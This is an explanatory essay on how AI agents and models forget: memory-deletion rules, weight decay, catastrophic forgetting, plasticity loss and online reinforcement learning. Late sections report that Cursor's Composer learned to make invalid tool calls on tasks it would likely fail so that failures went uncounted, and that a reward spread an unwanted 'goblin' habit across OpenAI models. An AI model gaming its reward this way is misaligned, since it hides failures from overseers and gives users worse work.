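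An agent that debugs software might have a general note, "restart the service", that matches a large share of requests and solves about half of them. A more specific note solves nearly all cases of one fault, which occurs every 50 rounds. The specific note's weight peaks at 0.2/(1 − 0.99^50), or about 0.51. When the fault occurs, the general note might have a similarity of 0.6 and the specific one 0.9. Their ranking scores are then 0.60 and 0.46, so the general note ranks first even though the specific one is more likely to solve the fault.

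Under Lai's rule, one match doesn't make another more likely, because a match depends only on the message and the record. In Generative Agents, however, retrieval resets a memory's age, which raises its recency and makes it more likely to be retrieved again. The memory tree has the same feedback if the selector takes the scores into account, since the chosen records keep their scores while the others lose weight. This resembles the urn with decay, where the color that isn't drawn loses weight.

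Some scores make popularity permanent. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, store conversations as a graph of people, places, preferences and other items, and delete items that score below 0.10. The score is

0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × connections + 0.20 × newness

The recency score halves every 90 days after an item's last access, and it is enough on its own to prevent deletion for about 163 days. The frequency score grows with the logarithm of the number of accesses and never falls. If it runs from 0 to 1, an item whose frequency score reaches 0.4 can never be deleted, even if the agent stops using it.

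Rana and colleagues define use more narrowly. Their system strengthens only the records that contributed to the agent's response, not those the agent retrieved but ignored. This prevents many undeserved renewals. But a record that contributed to a wrong response still counts as used, so the rule doesn't solve the problem of a frequently used note that often leads to wrong responses.

Memory can also narrow what an agent tries. *Demystify the Role of Memory in Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found that memory helped agents that improve one solution step by step, because they stopped repeating mistakes. For agents that search a tree of alternative solutions, memory made the work more stable but the search less varied, which could worsen the final results.

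### Deleting records by their results

Xiong and colleagues tested two rules for deleting memory records, one based on disuse and the other on outcomes. The first regularly removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. "Rarely" meant never in the health-records task and at most once in the other two practical tasks. The second removes records that have been retrieved at least five times if the later tasks they were retrieved for went badly on average. In the health-records task, the cutoff was a 70% success rate under strict checking.

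The table shows the results in the published version, again from Ida. All four agents stored only outputs that had passed the strict check.

| Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection | Artificial task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 51.0% | 85.4% | 71.0% |
| Rarely used | 38.6% | 50.9% | 80.8% | 67.7% |
| Poor results | 42.1% | 51.8% | 89.6% | 69.8% |
| Combined | 42.3% | 50.0% | 85.5% | 66.6% |

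Deleting rarely used records never improved performance, and it lowered it by 4.6 points on intrusion detection and 3.3 on the artificial task. Its benefit was a smaller store. In the preprint, the health-record agent ended with 302 records under this rule, compared with 1,012 without deletion. Deleting by outcome raised success by 3.4 points on health records and 4.2 on intrusion detection. Its 0.8-point gain on driving is small enough to be chance.

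Outcome-based deletion helps even when every stored output is correct, because a correct solution can be a bad example. Suppose an agent is asked for the number of patients but counts hospital admissions, and gets the right number because nobody was admitted twice that year. The record passes the strict check, but reusing its method gives wrong answers for years when patients were readmitted. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted records had led to outputs unlike the stored ones, even when the requests were similar. Ida notes that better retrieval might also reduce this problem, but the experiments didn't test this.

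The preprint is inconsistent about the combined rule. Its formula multiplies the two conditions, so a record would have to be both rarely used and unhelpful before the agent deleted it. Such a rule removes fewer records than either condition alone and should leave a larger store. The reported stores are smaller:

| Records left at the end | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
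| No deletion | 1,012 | 1,178 | 860 |
| Rarely used | 302 | 467 | 148 |
| Poor results | 784 | 846 | 755 |
| Combined | 248 | 323 | 82 |

The combined rule must therefore delete a record if either condition holds, and Ida's slides on the published version also use "or". In the preprint, the health-record agent using this rule had a success rate of 42.9% with 248 records, about a quarter of the number it would otherwise have kept. The published success rate is 42.3%.

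Outcome-based deletion depends on knowing the outcome. In the preprint, when a language model judged both what to store and what to delete, outcome-based deletion lowered the intrusion-detection score from 60.7% to 53.1% and the driving score from 37.0% to 34.0%. The health-records score rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.0%. Ida's slides don't include this test, and the intrusion-detection scores changed a lot in the published version, so the drop may be different there.

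An example shows how a weak judge does this damage. Suppose a good record leads to success 80% of the time and a bad one 20%, and the agent deletes a record if fewer than half of its first five uses look successful. With a perfect judge, the agent deletes 6% of the good records and 94% of the bad ones. Suppose instead that the judge recognizes only 60% of successes and mistakes 40% of failures for successes. A good record then appears to succeed 56% of the time and a bad one 44%, so the agent deletes 39% of the good records and 61% of the bad ones. Repeating the check after each further use deletes more good records.

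### Memory Worth

Simsek turns outcomes into a running score called Memory Worth. Each record has two counters, one for successful tasks in which the agent retrieved it and one for failed tasks. Its worth is

successes / (successes + failures)

and 0.5 if the agent has never retrieved it. If the agent retrieves several records at once, they share the credit or blame, either equally or in proportion to their assumed influence. Keeping two counters also shows how much evidence there is. A record with 8 successes and 2 failures has the same worth as one with 80 and 20, but the margin of error is about three times larger.

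Simsek proves that a record's worth converges to the probability that the agent succeeds when it retrieves that record. The proof assumes that this probability stays constant and that the agent keeps retrieving the record with at least some minimum probability, called an exploration floor. If a designer hides records with a low worth, those records get no new outcomes, so a record that scored low because of early bad luck stays low.

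In Simsek's main simulation, the agent retrieved 8 of 100 records at random in each of 10,000 episodes. The probability of success was the average usefulness of the eight, plus noise. The final ranking by worth had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking. This is about what one would expect, because each record determines only an eighth of the outcome, so the best and worst records differ by about 12 percentage points in success rate, and after 800 retrievals the chance error in each rate is about 1.8 points. After 1,000 episodes, or 80 retrievals per record, the same calculation gives a correlation of only about 0.5. An agent with thousands of records would need far more tasks to rank them all.

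Random retrieval is also the easiest case. In another simulation, some records tended to come up in harder tasks, and worth then had a correlation of −0.33 with true usefulness. Good records ranked below bad ones because they had been present at more failures. Calculating worth from the hard tasks alone raised the correlation to only 0.14. A useless record that always appears alongside a good one also gets a high score. In Simsek's simulation, the agent had to vary about 30% of its retrievals for the score to distinguish the two.

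### Age, use and outcome compared

The three kinds of rule lead to different mistakes. Suppose an agent's memory contains the four records below, and its designer is choosing between letting records expire after 30 days, deleting them after 30 days without use, and deleting those that have been used at least five times with a success rate below 60%.

| Record | Expiry after 30 days | 30 days without use | Under 60% success |
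|---|---|---|---|
| Good method, used daily | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
| Method that works half the time, used daily | Deleted | Kept | Usually deleted within weeks |
| Good method, used once every three months | Deleted | Deleted | Kept |
| Method used ten times a day that worked in 90 of 100 cases, then stopped working | Deleted 20 days after it stopped working | Kept | Deleted after 51 failures |

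Expiry needs no information about results and limits how long any error can last, but the agent has to relearn everything it still needs. Deletion by use saves space but keeps mediocre methods that the agent uses often. Deletion by outcome is the best way to choose what to remove here, provided someone or something can reliably tell success from failure.

Outcome averages are as slow to correct as any plain average. With Memory Worth, a record with 80 successes and 20 failures needs 61 failures in a row before its score falls below 0.5. If the system had always multiplied both counters by 0.95 before adding each new outcome, 10 failures would be enough, though the score would be noisier. Simsek leaves how the score behaves under changing conditions to future work. However, in one small test with real text, outdated records had a worth of 0.17 after 3,000 episodes, while useful specialized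 records had 0.77.

### When the tasks change and when the facts change

Xiong and colleagues also tested memory when the mix of tasks changed. They sorted the requests for the health-record and driving agents into three groups of similar requests and presented one group after another. The agents generally did almost as well as they did with the tasks in their usual order. The driving agent with strict selection and no deletion did better than its comparison agent, which deleted records and received the tasks in their usual order. On health records, the combined rule did better than deletion by outcome alone. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that removing unused records can help in a changing environment.

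This change is fairly mild, because the correct answer to each request stayed the same and only the frequency of requests changed. Records from the first group remained correct in the third, and the similarity search mostly left them out because the new requests looked different. An agent faces a harder problem when the request stays the same but the right answer changes, because the outdated record is then the closest match and the agent tends to copy it.

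LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories, includes 78 questions of this harder kind, where a fact changes between sessions and the latest version is correct. With GPT-4o-mini and the full, noisy history, Rana and colleagues found that their system answered 81.8% of all questions correctly, compared with 78.6% for plain retrieval without decay. On the questions about changed facts, where decay might be expected to help most, their system answered 58 correctly (74.4%) and plain retrieval answered 62 (79.5%). With the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, both answered 93.6% of these questions correctly.

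A difference of four questions could easily be chance, but decay may not have helped because the retention formula applies to whole topics. A user's old and new addresses probably belong to the same topic and fade together. The system also dates individual facts, which can show that one replaces another without any decay. In Bronsdon's test, a rule that favored the latest entry did no better than keeping everything, which also suggests that recency alone doesn't resolve such conflicts.

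### Long histories and tests of decay

Rana and colleagues also used a test with 11 scenarios in which an agent has to remember and update information during a conversation. When each scenario ran alone, their agent, using GPT-4.1-mini, solved an average of 9.2. When the scenarios were mixed together and each one's information was spread over up to 120,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word), it solved 6.7. An agent that kept as much of the conversation as fitted into its context solved 8.1 when the scenarios ran alone and 6.4 when they were mixed. The system with decay and selective retrieval did slightly better in long conversations, but its performance still dropped sharply as the conversations grew. It also differs from the simpler agent in many other ways, including how it sorts memories and breaks up questions, so these results don't show how much decay contributed.

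The results for the memory tree don't isolate the effect of decay either. Dao and colleagues tested it on questions that require web searches and other tools. On the 127 questions without attached files, Qwen3-8B answered 33.9% correctly with the memory tree and 20.5% with a complete history. A version with the same tree, selection and summaries but no scores reached only 18.9%. The scores clearly mattered for this model, but they combine decay with a lower starting value for failures and with the hiding of weak branches. With Llama-3.1-8B, a version that had summaries but no selection, scores or decay did slightly better than the full system, at 19.7% against 17.3%, a difference of three questions.

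Dao and colleagues separated the effects of the parts a little better in a test with 1,118 records, 409 of them deliberately false. With a complete history, false records affected 99.5% of the critical reasoning steps, compared with 41.9% for the full system. When they switched off the part that summarizes and hides branches but kept the scores, all the false records remained available to the agent. When they removed the scores and kept that part, less than 1% remained available. Lower scores thus made false records less likely to be chosen, but summarizing and hiding branches was what made them unavailable. The system started with an empty tree for each benchmark question, so these results concern memory within a task, not habits that build up over months of use.

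Rusu and colleagues built a much larger store, a single graph of 27,021 items from the chat histories for all 500 LongMemEval questions. Applying their forgetting rule once removed 9.8% of the items and 9.5% of the stored data. The share of answers that a language-model judge rated correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, with a margin of error on the change from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6. A second measure, word overlap with the correct answer, stayed the same.

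Forgetting therefore saved some space with little or no harm to the answers, but it didn't improve them. They could have been better, since the same kind of graph had reached 45.4% when each question had its own small store. Part of the drop from that score probably comes from mixing the histories of different users, which an assistant for one person wouldn't do. But the forgetting rule didn't recover any of the drop. It removes items that are old, rarely used and poorly connected, while the items that get in the way of a correct answer are often recent, popular and similar to the right one.

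## Forgetting in model weights under continued training

Training stores a success as small changes to many of a model's weights, so there is no separate entry that a program could age or delete. Later updates change the same weights again. The success doesn't fade with time alone. It fades only when the model trains on something else, at a rate that depends on the new training data.

### How training on one task erases another

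A model with two weights is enough to show this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are features of the input. In task A the input is (1, 0) and the right output is 1. In task B the input is (1, 1) and the right output is 0, so the tasks share the first feature. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight at every step by

η × (right output − actual output) × feature

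where η is the learning rate.

Both weights start at 0. Training on A raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0, because the second feature is absent from A. The model then trains only on B, where its output starts at 1 but should be 0. Each step lowers both weights equally until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. The model now gets B exactly right, but its output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.5, which is a very small example of catastrophic forgetting.

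The loss was avoidable, since weights of 1 and −1 would solve both tasks. But the errors on B contain no information about A, so training stops at the nearest weights that solve B.

One training step on B changes the output for A by η times the error on B times the overlap of the two inputs (the sum of the products of their corresponding features, here 1). If B's input were (0, 1), the overlap would be zero, and no amount of training on B would change the output for A. A success stored in weights therefore has no fixed decay rate. It can fade within hours or last indefinitely, depending on what the model is trained on next.

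### Controls that act as decay rates

Developers can slow this forgetting in several ways. The table applies them to the two-weight model after it has learned A. In the last five rows, training continues until the weights stop changing, and each penalty counts as much as the error on B.

| Training on B | Output for A (should be 1) | Output for B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps at η = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
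| 10 steps at η = 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Equal penalty for moving either weight | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Penalty for changing the output on B | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Penalty for moving only the weight that A uses | 1 | 0 |
| Examples of A mixed in | 1 | 0 |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, the model loses half a unit on A for every unit it learns on B. The controls in those rows affect only how much the model learns and forgets at that ratio. The next two change the ratio because they add information about A.

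Lowering the learning rate is the simplest way to reduce forgetting, but it works mainly because the model learns less. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the models' own correct answers at two learning rates, one a tenth of the other. At the lower rate, the models forgot less but never did as well on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

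A replay buffer stores past examples and mixes them into later training. This preserves what the model learned from examples still in the buffer, but later training can overwrite the rest. A buffer with room for only the latest 100,000 steps therefore protects a sliding window of recent experience. A buffer that keeps everything trains the model more on older examples. If a program draws one stored example at random at each step of a million-step run, it will draw the example from step 1,000 about seven times on average, and the one from step 500,000 only 0.7 times, because the older example is available for longer and is at first drawn from a smaller pool.

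Penalties can hold the weights near those of an earlier model. Elastic weight consolidation adds this term to the training error:

(c/2) Σₖ Fₖ(θₖ − θₖ*)²

Here θₖ* is the old value of weight k, c sets the strength, and Fₖ measures how sensitive the model's outputs on the old task are to that weight. In the two-weight model, F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so only w₂ changes. The method preserves only the skills that were measured when computing F.

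A KL penalty limits changes to a model's outputs instead of its weights. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and reinforcement learning for language models often penalizes divergence from an earlier model. The training program usually calculates this penalty on the current task's prompts, as in the fourth row of the table. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that these are the wrong prompts to use, because forgetting happens on the old tasks' prompts.

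In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads images and text, on five tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. GRPO and GSPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that compare several answers to the same question and reinforce the better ones. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers.

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five |
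|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

The KL penalty improved the final result here by 3.7 points, but Luo and colleagues call it unreliable because they found no consistent gain across the three model sizes they tested.

After each task, CPO, the paper's own method, marks the weights that moved furthest, on the assumption that these matter most for the task, and penalizes moving them later. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. The marked set can only grow, so over hundreds of tasks it might leave the model little room to learn. The test covered only five tasks, too few to show whether this happens.

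### Weight decay and the age of training data

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, including weights the current data don't affect. It is the closest thing in a neural network to pheromone evaporation. In the two-weight model, it eventually erases what was learned from A completely, because training on B never renews it.

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, calculate the memory length this implies. AdamW, a standard optimizer for large language models, updates each weight by

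w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

where λ is the weight decay setting and g is a rescaled gradient. This is a recency-weighted average with α = ηλ, so the memory length is 1/(ηλ) steps. At η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps. Many networks give the same output if all their weights shrink in proportion. For such networks, Wang and Aitchison prove that the product ηλ determines the course of training, apart from the starting conditions. Stronger weight decay therefore makes old updates fade faster and also gives the newest update a larger share of the total, as a larger α does in a value estimate.

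Actual forgetting is faster than this. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted test questions into the training data of language models and measured how long the models kept doing better on those questions than on new ones. A model with 124 million parameters saw some questions 144 times. After 12.5 billion more tokens of other text, it did no better on them than on new questions. For OLMo-7B, four repetitions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87% of that gain. If the decay was exponential, the half-life was about 8,500 steps.

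In Bordt and colleagues' experiments with different settings, the advantage always shrank faster than weight decay alone would imply. It also shrank without weight decay, so new data must have overwritten much of it. When they kept training a model on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before the advantage was gone. Repetition had an effect like renewal by use. Questions spread evenly through training left a stronger trace than questions concentrated near the end. These results concern test questions in ordinary text, so a habit an agent learned through rewards may fade at a different speed.

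### The primacy bias and resets

A network can also fail in the opposite way, by retaining its early training so strongly that later evidence has little effect. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. After the first 100 steps of experience, they updated the agent 100,000 times on those steps alone. They then let it learn normally, but it still hadn't recovered almost a million steps later.

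In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed badly. They then gave its stored experience to a new agent with fresh weights, which quickly learned to run well. The stored data were therefore good enough to produce a better policy, but the first network could no longer learn from them.

As a remedy, they reset part of the network to random values at regular intervals and kept the replay buffer. They tested this with three algorithms, one on 26 Atari games and two on simulated robots. The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs.

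| Algorithm | What they reset | Interval in steps | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR (Atari) | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC (robots, from measurements) | Whole network | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ (robots, from images) | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

Performance fell after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Resets brought no major benefit on tasks where the original agent already did well. They helped most when the agent made many updates per step, more than doubling SAC's score at 32 updates.

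Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful. A reset discards the learned behavior but keeps the experience needed to relearn it, which is almost the reverse of deleting an agent's notes while leaving its weights alone. It works only if someone has kept the old experience. A deployed agent's users would also notice the temporary drop in performance.

### Loss of plasticity

The primacy bias comes from overtraining on a small amount of data. A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things, after a long series of ordinary tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained image networks on thousands of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. The tasks didn't get harder, so any fall in accuracy meant that the networks were learning less well. Early on, they classified up to 88% of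 the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers. An earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reported a drop from 89% to 77%.

In another test, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognize 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time while continuing to train on the old ones. At first, the earlier training made it more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 kinds, it began to fall behind the network trained from scratch, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Catastrophic forgetting can't explain the gap, because the old images were still in the training data.

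A simulated ant-like robot did even worse. Its walking improved for about three million time steps and then declined sharply. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, although its environment had not changed. Most units in its network had become almost inactive.

Keeping the weights small helped in many cases, but very small weights kept the robot from settling on a good way of walking. Continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues' own method, also helped in many cases. At each step, it gives a tiny share of the least-used units new random weights. This preserves the units that contribute to the output and discards others, much as a memory system deletes unused records, but it also creates capacity for learning.

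Replay may help too, but perhaps only with a suitable network. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports success with replay in a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a long series of scrambled-digit tasks. The paper compared this with an ordinary network without replay, so the results don't separate the effect of replay from that of the Transformer.

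### Plasticity in language models

These experiments used networks that are small by current standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

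Training on other languages at first made most of the models faster at learning Vietnamese. Eventually they all became slower again, the smallest almost immediately and the larger ones much later. The changes were small, in the range of a few percent or less for most models. A fitted formula puts the onset at

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

language blocks of 5 billion tokens each, where P is the number of parameters. (The exact exponent is 0.8269.) Doubling a model's size therefore delays the onset by about 77%. For a billion parameters the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for seven billion about 9 trillion. For 70 billion it gives roughly 60 trillion, four times the 15 trillion that Bordt and colleagues cite for Llama 3 70B, but that model is more than 200 times larger than any in the experiment.

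Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when all eight languages were mixed from the start, so the loss doesn't require abrupt changes of task. A long memory for old updates doesn't seem to be the cause either. With the largest model's settings, the memory length from weight decay was 10,000 steps, and training on each language took 9,537. By the end of a cycle, direct traces of the first language had decayed to about 0.1%. The model can lose old updates but keep changes in its internal structure that make it harder to train. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured inactive units, weight sizes and attention patterns, but none of these measures consistently tracked the decline in plasticity.

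Stronger weight decay may still help a model learn later. Han, Bordt and colleagues (*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, 2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different weight decay settings, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The usual setting is 0.1. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, 1.0 gave the best performance on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, though it makes the memory length ten times shorter than 0.1 does at the same learning rate. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the best setting was 0.3, even though 0.1 had given a better model before fine-tuning. A developer who picks the setting that performs best at release can therefore end up with a model that learns less afterward.

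### Learning from the model's own outputs

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training examples come from. In supervised fine-tuning, people or another model usually write them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers call examples on-policy if the current version of the model produced them.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, so they could compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. With supervised fine-tuning,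 gains on the new task came with substantial losses on those tests, most clearly in mathematics.

They found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, averaged over the new task's prompts:

Σ p₀ ln(p₀/p)

The sum is over possible answers, and p₀ and p are an answer's probabilities before and after training. This quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits, and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58% in the digit experiment.

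The digit task also shows why reinforcement learning tends to change a model less. The network only had to output a digit of the right parity, so any even digit was correct for a picture of a 4. Suppose the original network gives 50% to "4", 5% to "0", 20% to the other even digits and 25% to odd ones. If reinforcement learning keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, each even digit's probability is divided by 0.75, so "4" rises to 67% and "0" to 7%. With p₀ and p swapped in the formula, the divergence is ln(1/0.75), or 0.29. Always labeling the picture "0" in supervised training is just as correct, but it leads to a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0.

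Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under some simplifying conditions, that reinforcement learning converges to whichever correct solution has the smallest divergence of this swapped kind. This divergence predicted forgetting almost as well as the other, at 93%. The researchers also built supervised examples that minimized the divergence, and training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore comes from the answers the model learns, so other training methods can have it too.

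A further experiment showed that reinforcement learning forgets less because it trains on the model's own answers (on-policy data), not because it penalizes wrong ones. An algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, forgot about as little as GRPO. Another that used both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

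Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests. Training on answers the model had written before training began did not prevent forgetting. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, so the answers don't have to come from the very latest version of the model.

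### Later tests of RL's Razor

Some later work supports the basic finding. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning only negligibly reduced instruction following in a family of Qwen models. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers another explanation for why training on correct examples can harm performance on earlier tasks. In its simplified model, supervised training also fits the style of the examples, which shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on those tasks.

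In Luo and colleagues' five-task test, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the losses were still substantial. Between learning the tasks and the end of the series, GRPO without a KL penalty lost 11 points, GSPO lost 14, and supervised fine-tuning lost 22. They chose recent tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in the model's original training. Skills that a model has already partly learned may be easier to retain, which could make forgetting look milder in older tests.

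Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, question the role of KL divergence. In their experiment, the model trained with reinforcement learning retained more of its earlier skills although its divergence from the original was larger. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original model had used for the task, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. (Attention heads are components that pass information between words.)

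This result is weaker evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues than it seems, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on prompts from the old tasks, not the new one. It also doesn't contradict Luo and colleagues. They prove that a small divergence on old prompts limits forgetting, but a large divergence doesn't have to cause forgetting, since a model can change its wording and still be right. The experiment also used only one model, and reinforcement learning started from the supervised version of that model, so the two methods had different starting points.

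Training on on-policy data may not prevent forgetting if the feedback pulls the model away from its original preferences. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyzes a method in which a teacher guides the model's own answers. It shows that, if forgetting grows with KL divergence, the teacher causes additional forgetting when its preferences among equally successful answers differ from the original model's.

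### Models retrained on live feedback

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs this kind of training on models that people are using. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

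0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favors showing it only if p is above 25%.

The update formula requires on-policy data, meaning suggestions made by the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next step, and release and collection together take 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model, which C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates to September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main gain was fewer unwanted suggestions.

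Each update in the coding agent Composer's five-hour cycle uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. Jackson and colleagues say the fast cycle keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy, and that using older data would increase the risk of reinforcing a behavior beyond the point where it helps. In a live comparison, the retrained model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

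Habits learned from the data therefore outlast the data themselves, which expire after about one cycle. Each update starts from the previous update's weights, so a behavior learned months ago can persist until new feedback or unrelated training changes it. If users keep accepting the behavior, each cycle reinforces it. Neither of Cursor's accounts gives a learning rate or a weight decay setting, so outsiders can't calculate how quickly a habit would fade without reinforcement.

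Discarding training examples can also teach a model unwanted behavior. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never counted against it. For example, if success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1, a task with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, so the model does better if the attempt is discarded. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

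The tests and the starting model can stay the same while the weights change. Before each release, Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant losses. Cursor built Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model as its predecessor, with 20 times more reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 uses the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Going back to such a checkpoint removes all the habits that live training added, so developers then have to retrain whatever they want to keep.

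Other developers use slower or simpler loops. Cognition, which makes coding agents, says its engineers noticed that its agent lacked tools for looking up definitions in code, added them to both the product and the training setup, and retrained. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a system that learns from accepted and rejected code completions and is deployed only if its acceptance rate is higher than the original model's in a live test.

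When releases are frequent, comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a cumulative loss. A five-hour cycle allows about 34 releases a week. If each release lost 0.2 points on some old skill, each drop could be mistaken for noise while the total loss reached almost 7 points in a week. Comparing with a fixed older model would reveal the loss, provided the tests cover that skill.

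## Undoing a reinforced behavior in a running system

Developers who discover a bad habit in a running agent can intervene or wait for the habit to fade. Waiting works only if the agent has stopped renewing the stored information that produces the habit. Most interventions change only one place where the agent stores what it has learned, such as its notes or weights, so a copy elsewhere can bring the habit back. Interventions can also remove useful learning, including safety rules that the agent rarely needs.

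### Waiting

Suppose an agent chooses at each step between a habit and an alternative, in proportion to their weights. The alternative has a fixed weight of 10. The habit's weight w shrinks by 1% per step and grows by 1 whenever the agent follows the habit and the system scores this as a success. On average, gain and loss balance when

w/(w + 10) = 0.01w

which gives w = 90. The agent then follows the habit 90% of the time, however long anyone waits.

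Now suppose the system stops scoring the habit as a success, while the decay rate stays the same. The trace halves every 69 steps. The habit falls to half of the agent's choices after about 220 steps and to 10% after about 440. The agent follows the habit about 230 more times before it dies out. That many repetitions may be acceptable if the habit is an annoying turn of phrase, but not if it is deleting the wrong files.

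Removing only part of the reinforcement has surprisingly little effect. If a share f of the habit's uses still counts as successes, the habit settles at 1 − 0.1/f of all choices:

| Uses still scored as successes | Choices that follow the habit in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% or fewer | 0% |

Raising the decay rate to 5% would also bring the habit down to 50%, but it would cut the memory length of every useful trace from 100 steps to 20.

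Waiting does nothing to a habit stored in the weights of a model that nobody is training.

### Removing the reward or forcing exploration

Removing the reward disrupts little other learning, but the learned behavior remains until it fades or something overwrites it. Leaving the reward in place can be worse. Jackson and colleagues note that Composer's incentive to ask questions instead of editing never reversed, so the habit would have kept growing if they had only waited.

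A habit can outlast its reward if it has already spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which ChatGPT's models increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The cause was a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. As the habit grew under the Nerdy prompt, it grew by nearly the same proportion without it.

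OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and many of its training examples contained goblins and gremlins. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then added an instruction to its coding agent's prompt that suppresses the habit there but leaves it in the weights.

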